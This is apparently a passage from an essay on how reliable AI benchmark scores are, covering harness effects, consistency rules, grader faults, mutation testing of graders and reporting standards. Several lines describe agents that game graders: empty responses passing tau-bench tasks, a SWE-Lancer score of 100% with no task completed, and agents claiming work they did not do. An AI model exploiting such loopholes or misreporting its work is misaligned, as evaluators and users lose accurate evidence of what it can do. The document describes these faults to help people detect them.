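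The effect can be large. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model, scored 62.7% on the standard harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's adapter. Even with reasoning turned off, it scored 96.7% with the adapter, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. She also notes that many reports, including her own outlet's, compared the 99.9% with 7.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which was scored on the standard harness. Astra still led by 62.7% to 7.8% on that harness, so the mismatch exaggerated its lead but didn't change the ranking.

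In July, a change of harness may have changed the ranking. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a dispute over the official result, which put Sol far behind Claude Opus 5's 30.2%. The official harness had discarded Sol's reasoning after every action. OpenAI kept the reasoning, summarised old context instead of cutting it off, and reported that Sol came out ahead. ARC Prize replied that it used a standard set-up, without provider-specific settings, to keep comparisons fair.

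Both positions are reasonable, but they support different claims. The standard harness shows how models compare when each uses the same simple software. The adapter comes closer to showing what a customer could get from the model. Giving every model the same harness doesn't guarantee that each loses the same number of points, and in these results they clearly don't.

### Easy questions answered correctly every time

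A rule that demands consistency can also change the order. If a model answers correctly 95% of the time, independently on each try, its chance of being right ten times in a row is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60.$$

Requiring a model to answer each question correctly ten times in a row turns a small difference near the top of the scale into a large one. A model that is right 98% of the time on every question would pass 82% of questions, while one that is right 96% of the time would pass 66%. The better model stays ahead because raising both accuracies to the tenth power doesn't change their order.

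The order can change if the models spread their mistakes differently:

| Model | One try | Ten tries, all correct |
|---|---|---|
| Right 95% of the time on every question | 95% | 60% |
| Always right on 90% of questions, always wrong on the rest | 90% | 90% |

The model that makes more mistakes overall is more consistent, and it scores higher under the stricter rule. It may also be more useful if users can learn which questions to avoid.

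*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of rule to easy questions. The benchmark, which Google DeepMind released on 24 November, has 544 prompts in 136 families of four closely related questions. One prompt asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The strict measure gives credit only when a model is consistently right across repeated attempts and the related versions.

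The top five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. On the strict measure, they scored between 80.5% and 92.4%. On the lenient measure, which required only one success in four tries, all five scored 100%, so they could do the tasks, but not reliably. Across all 18 models, the gap between the two measures ranged from 7.6 points for the most consistent model to 80.1 for the least consistent.

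Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, ranks OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first and GPT-6.2 Sol second, ahead of Google's own Gemini 4 Neon. The top five models were within two points of one another on a single try, so there was hardly any order to change. The strict rule mainly separated models that had looked the same, though Rojas describes the result as a reshuffle. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) describes the general problem that a benchmark gives little help in choosing between models once the best ones have nearly the same score.

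Each family grew out of a question that at least one of five older models had got wrong at least once in four tries, so failure rates on the exam are probably higher than on easy questions in general. Two of those five models were Google's, two were Anthropic's and one was OpenAI's. If models from the same company share weaknesses, this selection would have slightly favoured OpenAI, though there is no evidence of how much.

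### Shared errors and peculiar errors

Suppose model A leads model B by $L$ points, and a stricter test takes $\ell_A$ points from A and $\ell_B$ from B. Their order changes only if

$$\ell_A - \ell_B > L.$$

A new test reverses the order of two models only if the leader loses more points than the other model and the difference is larger than the original lead. Exposing an error that all the models make can therefore lower their scores a lot without changing the ranking. If only some models make the error, the ranking can change even when the average score barely moves.

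Nearly all the agents made the numeric password error in the Django task. The added test rejected patches from 25 agents, lowering each of their scores by a fifth of a point. Across all of SWE-ABS's tests, the agents' scores fell by similar enough amounts that their ranking mostly held, with a rank correlation of 0.82.

GPT-5 dropped in the maintainers' ranking because of its poorer code quality, a weakness the other models shared less. ELIZA's place among the Turing-test witnesses changed because it was the only one that wasn't a language model. Uneven grading errors can also change a ranking, since a grader that accepts more of model A's wrong answers than model B's can put the worse model first.

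Whether an error is shared depends on who is being compared. Several leading Go programs misjudged large rings. If they were all equally bad at judging them, a test with rings would leave the ranking among programs unchanged but would put amateurs above all of them. Paul's claim has the same limit, since he reports that rankings survive within a cohort of models.

Models in general may share most of their strengths and weaknesses. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied principal component analysis to the scores of many models. This method finds the weighted sums of scores that best account for the differences between models. In one pattern, which accounted for about half of the variation, models that did well on one benchmark also did well on nearly all the others. This explains why models so often keep the same order when the benchmark changes.

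A weaker, statistically borderline pattern separated Anthropic's Claude models from OpenAI's. The Claude models did relatively well on tasks such as operating a computer, and relatively badly on video and very hard mathematics. A new benchmark for computer use would therefore tend to raise their ranking, and one for video would tend to lower it. The newest models covered date from 2025, so the details have probably changed.

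Epoch AI suggests two explanations for the common pattern. A single underlying ability may help with everything, or developers may train their models for every kind of task that customers want. If the second is right, rankings are less secure than they look, because a test of something that only one developer had trained for could reorder the models.

### If every grader needs a better grader

SWE-ABS corrected the original coding tests, and Yao and colleagues' audit disputed many of SWE-ABS's rejections. Somebody else would have to check the audit, and this checking seems to have no end. If a score is only as good as its grader, and only a better grader can show how good that grader is, it may seem that no capability claim is secure.

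Schmon argues in *Measuring the Ruler* that a benchmark that supports a claim about one system may not support the same claim about another, because the second may have learned in a way that lets it pass without the ability. The benchmark therefore needs a new check for each new model. *The Evaluation Trap* adds that as developers build systems to pass the tests, people can gradually come to understand the capability as whatever the tests detect. Adding another grader would not reveal this mistake if it used the same definition.

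One reply is that some verdicts don't depend on trusting the grader. If a test rejects a patch because a numeric password crashes the program, anyone can run the program to confirm the crash, so it doesn't matter that a language model wrote the test. Checking a counterexample is also usually much easier than finding one or writing a correct program, so each step of the regress needn't be as uncertain as the one before.

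This works only for rejections, because a patch may still be wrong even if nobody has found a counterexample. It also works only where people agree about what the program should do. Wang and colleagues, for example, could not decide about most of the patches they inspected by hand.

Independent tests can support one another. If each of two graders accepts 20% of wrong outputs and their mistakes are unrelated, both will accept only 4%. If the second grader accepts half of the wrong outputs that the first accepted, both will accept 10%. Agreement between different methods is more convincing than agreement between copies of one method. On SWE-bench Verified, generated tests and code review by maintainers both showed that a substantial share of passing patches didn't work. The two estimates of that share differed, so together they support the general finding better than any particular number.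 Eight LLM judges provide much less support than eight independent graders would, because they often accept the same wrong answers.

Formal checking comes closest to ending the regress in which every checker needs its own checker. A proof checker such as Lean lets us rely on a small program that has been run on thousands of proofs, rather than on a reader's attention. This practically ends the regress for the steps of the proof, but a person still has to judge whether the formal statement says what the author meant. Most of what people want from AI, such as readable code or a useful research proposal, has no formal statement to check.

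None of these replies helps when the definition of a capability has drifted towards what the test measures. To deal with that, a tester has to check whether the score predicts what happens under new conditions. *The Evaluation Trap* accepts this standard for its own method and says people should reject the method if ordinary benchmarks predict behaviour in unfamiliar conditions equally well. Testers had to build the games in ARC-AGI-3 to find out that a score of around 80% on ARC-AGI-2 predicted very little about performance on them.

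## How to report a result together with its test

Readers can judge a capability claim only if the tester publishes the details that could change it, and most benchmark papers omit some of them. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from six leading conferences up to 2024. A team of 29 experts recorded how each paper defined the ability it set out to measure, chose the tasks, marked the answers and supported its conclusions.

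| What the paper did | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Compared the results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Compared the results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

Nearly half of the definitions covered contested concepts such as harmlessness. Of the benchmarks, 81.3% used exact matching to score at least some answers, a method that can reject a correct answer in an unexpected format.

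These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without publishing them at a conference.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations and apply them to GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems:

| Recommendation | How GSM8K does |
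|---|---|
| Define what the benchmark measures | Clear, but doesn't separate reading comprehension from reasoning |
| Measure only that | Also requires arithmetic, and has no built-in calculator |
| Choose representative tasks | Varied problems that people checked, but no reworded versions |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Doesn't apply, because the problems were new |
| Prepare for contamination | No questions held back, and models later did worse on a similar new set |
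| Use statistics to compare models | Large sample, with results from several runs |
| Analyse the errors | No analysis |
| Justify the benchmark's validity | Compares itself with older sets, but doesn't show how school problems relate to reasoning in general |

Benchmark builders who follow the accompanying checklist will validate the software that extracts answers and look for scoring biases, but they won't have to measure how often the grader passes wrong answers or fails right ones.

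### What a higher score should mean

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that evaluators should also state their theory of capability, meaning what they take a higher score to show. Most evaluators simply average the marks, which treats every question as equally informative. Item response theory, which underlies many adaptive exams for people, estimates an ability $\theta$ from results on questions of known difficulty $b$. In its simplest form,

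$$\Pr(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}.$$

If a model gets half of a set of equally difficult questions right, its ability $\theta$ equals their difficulty $b$. A score of 50% therefore implies an ability of −1 if the questions have $b = -1$, and 1 if they have $b = 1$.

Jo and Wilson applied several such theories to the same answers from seven open models on eight language tasks. One Qwen model was equally accurate at recognising whether a list contained a word from a given category and at spotting sarcasm. Its estimated ability under item response theory was higher on the first task, where the questions were harder.

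Two other theories divided ability into separate skills. Under one, only weak social reasoning could explain poor film recommendations. The other also allowed for gaps in the model's knowledge of the world, and its estimates of social reasoning were markedly higher.

Averaging and item response theory ranked the models similarly, so the choice between them matters more for describing what a model can do than for picking the best one. The richer theories also need more information, such as the difficulty of every question or a decision about which skills each question requires.

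Jo and Wilson propose that evaluators publish an Evaluation Card with four entries:

1. What a higher score is supposed to mean.
2. Whether the tasks share a structure, such as a set of underlying skills.
3. Which sources of variation the evaluator averaged over, and which they held fixed.
4. Whether the conclusions hold under other plausible theories of capability.

For the third entry, Jo and Wilson would report that they averaged over different wordings of each question. They held the sampling settings fixed and didn't let models pick the best of several attempts. An evaluator could fill in the whole card correctly and still have a faulty grader.

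### Testing the grader before the models

A tester can find many grader faults without running a model, by giving the grader outputs whose correct verdict is known. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) offers a checklist for benchmarks of AI agents and applies it to ten popular ones. Seven had graders whose verdicts didn't reliably show whether the agent had done the task. Seven, not all the same ones, had tasks that an agent could pass without the intended ability or fail despite having it. All ten had gaps in how they reported results.

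In τ-bench, an agent deals with a simulated customer and updates a company's database. Some tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent is supposed to refuse. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than the 35% that a GPT-4o agent had scored. On another benchmark, SWE-Lancer, an agent could score 100% without completing any tasks.

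These simple controls cover the most basic faults:

| What the tester submits | Correct verdict | What a wrong verdict reveals |
|---|---|---|
| The reference solution | Pass | A broken task or grader |
| A right answer in another accepted format | Pass | A grader that is too strict |
| Nothing at all | Fail, if the task requires an action | Credit for no work |
| A claim to have done the work, without doing it | Fail | A grader that checks only the agent's words |

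The inputs in a test need the same scrutiny. Suppose a program should replace negative numbers with zero and leave others unchanged. If every random input is negative, a program that always returns zero will pass. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, overestimated agents' success by 31 percentage points because its random tests covered too few kinds of input. When Zhu and colleagues applied their checklist to CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, they reduced its overestimate by 33 points.

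*When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) describes a subtler fault, which appeared when Chen connected separate scoring software to τ-bench. The grader compares the database the agent leaves behind with the one the reference solution produces. To produce the second, it resets the database and runs the reference solution. It did not restore the agent's version afterwards, which was harmless in the benchmark's own software because that software reads the verdict only once. Chen's software requested a second verdict after the session ended, so the grader compared the reference solution's database with itself. Even an agent that said goodbye without changing anything passed the database check.

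Chen then replayed the agents' recorded actions on a clean database. Over 4,320 runs, the overall success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%.

| Agent | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.0% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 97.7% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.9% | 71.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.6% | 52.5% |

DeepSeek's original lead was within the margin of error. After the correction, DeepSeek trailed Qwen3.7-Plus by 8.8 points, with a 95% interval of 2.0 to 15.6, so the fault had hidden a real difference on these tasks.

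Chen deliberately inserted such faults to find out which checks would catch them, applying mutation testing to the grader instead of to a program. Chen tried 21 faulty versions of the grader in three settings each. In 57 of the 63 combinations, the faulty grader behaved measurably differently from the original. Basic controls caught 34 of these, and a fuller set of eight checks caught 54 without raising a false alarm on the repaired grader. In nine of the 20 additional cases, the grader's verdicts depended on the order in which it scored the runs. In six it failed to restore the database after an error, and in five it rejected right answers in a different format.

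Chen designed the faults, so we can't use the result of 54 out of 57 to estimate how many unknown faults the checks would catch. None of the checks detected that the grader accepted a required number inside a longer one, such as 100 when the answer was 10. Chen also couldn't apply the method to a second benchmark, because outside software couldn't reconstruct the correct final state there.

Known-answer controls show that a grader has a fault, but not how often it errs on a model's real outputs. To measure that, an expert has to regrade a random sample of passes and failures. The tester can then correct the score for the grader's error rates. *How to Create a Benchmark* (Steunebrink, 2026) recommends both control submissions and a trial of the judges before a benchmark goes into use.

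### No leaderboard without an audit trail

People who read a leaderboard usually can't tell whether anyone ran such checks. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes the norm "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would accompany the score wherever it appears, and would contain:

- the results of any human review of the benchmark, including which tasks the reviewers removed
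- details that the tests require but the tasks don't mention, such as the name of a function
- the steps taken to limit leakage of the answers
- the remaining uncertainty
- a second score on the cleaner part of the benchmark, if there is one

Ganhotra would apply the same rule to companies' private benchmarks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported a score of 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4. It disclosed nothing about how it had built or vetted the benchmark, so outsiders could not check either number.

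A trail would have made the faults in SWE-Bench Pro much easier to interpret. OpenAI reported that about 30% of the tasks were broken, but Ganhotra notes that it didn't publish the labels for individual tasks. Anyone with those labels and a model's results could have counted the model's passes on broken tasks and calculated its score on the rest. Without the labels, readers can work out only the minimum number of passes on broken tasks.

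Ganhotra's items mostly describe the benchmark. Readers also need to know how the tester ran the model, since GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on the same ARC-AGI-3 games depending on the software around it.

### Official and sector guidance

Most official guidance is voluntary or still in draft. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a draft that NIST, the US standards institute, released in January 2026. The draft covers setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST has also published statistical methods for estimating the uncertainty of scores, with examples from 22 models on three benchmarks. In November it released another draft, on measuring how much AI improves people's performance at a task. *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments until 22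 February 2027.

NAAIMES, an international network of government AI institutes, completed its first guidance in July. The guidance (NAAIMES, 2026) doesn't cover evaluations of agents, and refers readers to NIST's January draft and a METR protocol for advice on matters such as scaffolding. It also leaves out how to build an evaluation and how to interpret the results, so an evaluator could follow it carefully and still draw a much broader conclusion than the test supports.

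In the European Union, benchmark results can have legal consequences. Reuel points out in *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?* that Article 51 of the AI Act lists benchmarks among the indicators for deciding whether a model poses systemic risk. Developers of such models have heavier obligations. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) note in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that tests for dangerous capabilities are also a key part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

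STREAM, their own reporting standard, is much more specific about graders and elicitation. Its 28 questions cover what a company's report discloses about benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities. Some questions are alternatives, such as those for human graders and those for automatic graders.

| Subject | What the report should disclose |
|---|---|
| Human graders | Who they were, how they graded and how often they agreed |
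| LLM judges | The model used, any changes to it, how it graded, and whether anyone compared it with human or other automatic graders |
| Elicitation | The exact model version, the safety measures active during testing, and the elicitation techniques in detail |
| Results | The number of runs, the uncertainty, and results under other test conditions |
| Interpretation | What result would have shown that the capability was present or absent |

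The questions on elicitation matter most when a score is low. McCaslin and colleagues point out that a low score may reflect the model's limits, weak elicitation, or refusals caused by safeguards that a determined user might get around. Critics of the companies' 2025 reports complained that they couldn't distinguish between these explanations.

STREAM assesses the quality of the reporting, not of the test. As its summary checklist is worded, a company could satisfy the question about comparing its LLM judge with other graders by stating that it had made no comparison. Readers would at least know that the company had not checked the judge this way.

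### Two claims written out in full

A report can disclose everything and still draw the wrong conclusion from the score. Reuel's example is the launch of Claude Opus 4.5, when Anthropic presented 87% on GPQA as evidence of "graduate level reasoning". GPQA consists of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. One reader might think the score means the model can write a research paper, and another might think it means the model can help with homework. Reuel considers even Anthropic's description too broad. The score directly supports only the claim that the model chose the right option for 87% of the questions.

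The table uses results from earlier sections to give the details behind one positive and one negative claim. The positive claim is that GPT-5.6 Sol solves 80.5% of coding issues. The negative claim, a common summary of Apple's study, is that reasoning models break down on complex puzzles.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol on SWE-bench Verified | Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on the Tower of Hanoi |
|---|---|---|
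| Tasks | 500 real issues from 12 open-source Python projects | Listing every move for ten disks |
| Grader | Tests from the original fixes and the projects' existing tests | A program that checked each move |
| Known false passes | 61 of 805 passing patches, according to an AI audit | None |
| Known false fails | At least 75 tasks have tests that can reject correct patches; the number rejected is unknown | None at ten disks, but lists for 13 or more wouldn't fit the token limit |
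| Conditions | Two attempts per issue; the issues and fixes were public | 25 attempts per puzzle size, no tools, at most 64,000 tokens |
| Uncertainty | About 3.5 points either way | Even 25 failures in a row would allow a true success rate of up to 11% |
| Strongest test | 74.4% survived an audit with new tests for each patch | Gemini 2.5 Pro still failed from about eight disks when asked for a few moves at a time |
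| Not tested | Whether maintainers would merge the patches; other programming languages | Models that could write and run programs |

The margin for Sol counts its two attempts at each issue as one, because they probably tend to succeed or fail together. If the attempts were independent, the margin would be about 2.5 points. Neither figure includes errors by the grader or the audit.

With these details available, the claims themselves can be short:

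> On 500 public Python issues, 80.5% of GPT-5.6 Sol's patches passed the benchmark's tests, and 74.4% also survived an AI audit.

> Without tools and with at most 64,000 tokens, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 almost never listed a full solution to the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi.

The negative claim says "almost never listed" instead of "cannot solve" because other models did solve a larger version by writing a program.

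Conditions that seem like details can change which ability a test measures. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) considers a test of whether a model can discover a security flaw in some code. If the flaw was in the model's training data, the model may be repeating a known attack. If the flaw is newer than the training data but the model has internet access, it may look the flaw up. Cutting off the internet prevents this, but real attackers usually have access, so a failure without it is weaker evidence about the actual risk.

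Gekker and colleagues also recommend that testers agree, before they see the results, on the level at which a capability becomes dangerous. A company may release a harmful model if a test misses a dangerous capability. A threshold that is too strict may lead the company to restrict a useful model, and people may no longer trust the test by the time a real danger appears.

### What fuller reporting costs

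The fastest checks take minutes. Chen's full set ran in about 11 minutes on τ-bench's retail tasks, compared with just over six for the basic set. Expert grading is far slower. QEDBench's experts spent an average of at least 44 minutes grading each university-level proof. At that rate, regrading a sample of 200 would take almost 150 hours.

It therefore makes sense to run the automatic controls first and save the experts for faults the controls can't find. AI systems can take over some of the remaining work. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) presents one that looks for problems in individual tasks, such as hidden requirements of the software environment. But such a system is another grader, so someone has to check a sample of its verdicts too.

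Publishing the tests lets outsiders find faults, but it also lets the answers get into training data. Researchers were able to regrade SWE-bench because models' patches were public, but publishing outputs has the same drawback, since a passing patch is a solution. A tester can avoid much of this problem by publishing the benchmark's design, a few sample tasks and the grader's error rates while keeping the other tasks private. For sensitive material, McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving the details to an independent body and including its statement in the report. Readers then have to trust that body because they can't check the details themselves.

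Not every test needs all this. Jo and Wilson acknowledge that developers who run a benchmark many times a day want a simple average they can compute quickly. The full account matters more when people outside the team use a score to decide whether to buy a product or whether a model is safe.

Even then, many readers will see only the number. Ganhotra imagines an engineering director who sees "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a sales presentation and reorganises a team around the model. The companies' announcements for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned signs of memorisation, but in notes attached to the scores. A caveat is harder to miss if it changes the headline. A slide has room for "80.5%, or 74.4% after an audit" instead of "80.5%", and for "passed the benchmark's tests" instead of "solved".
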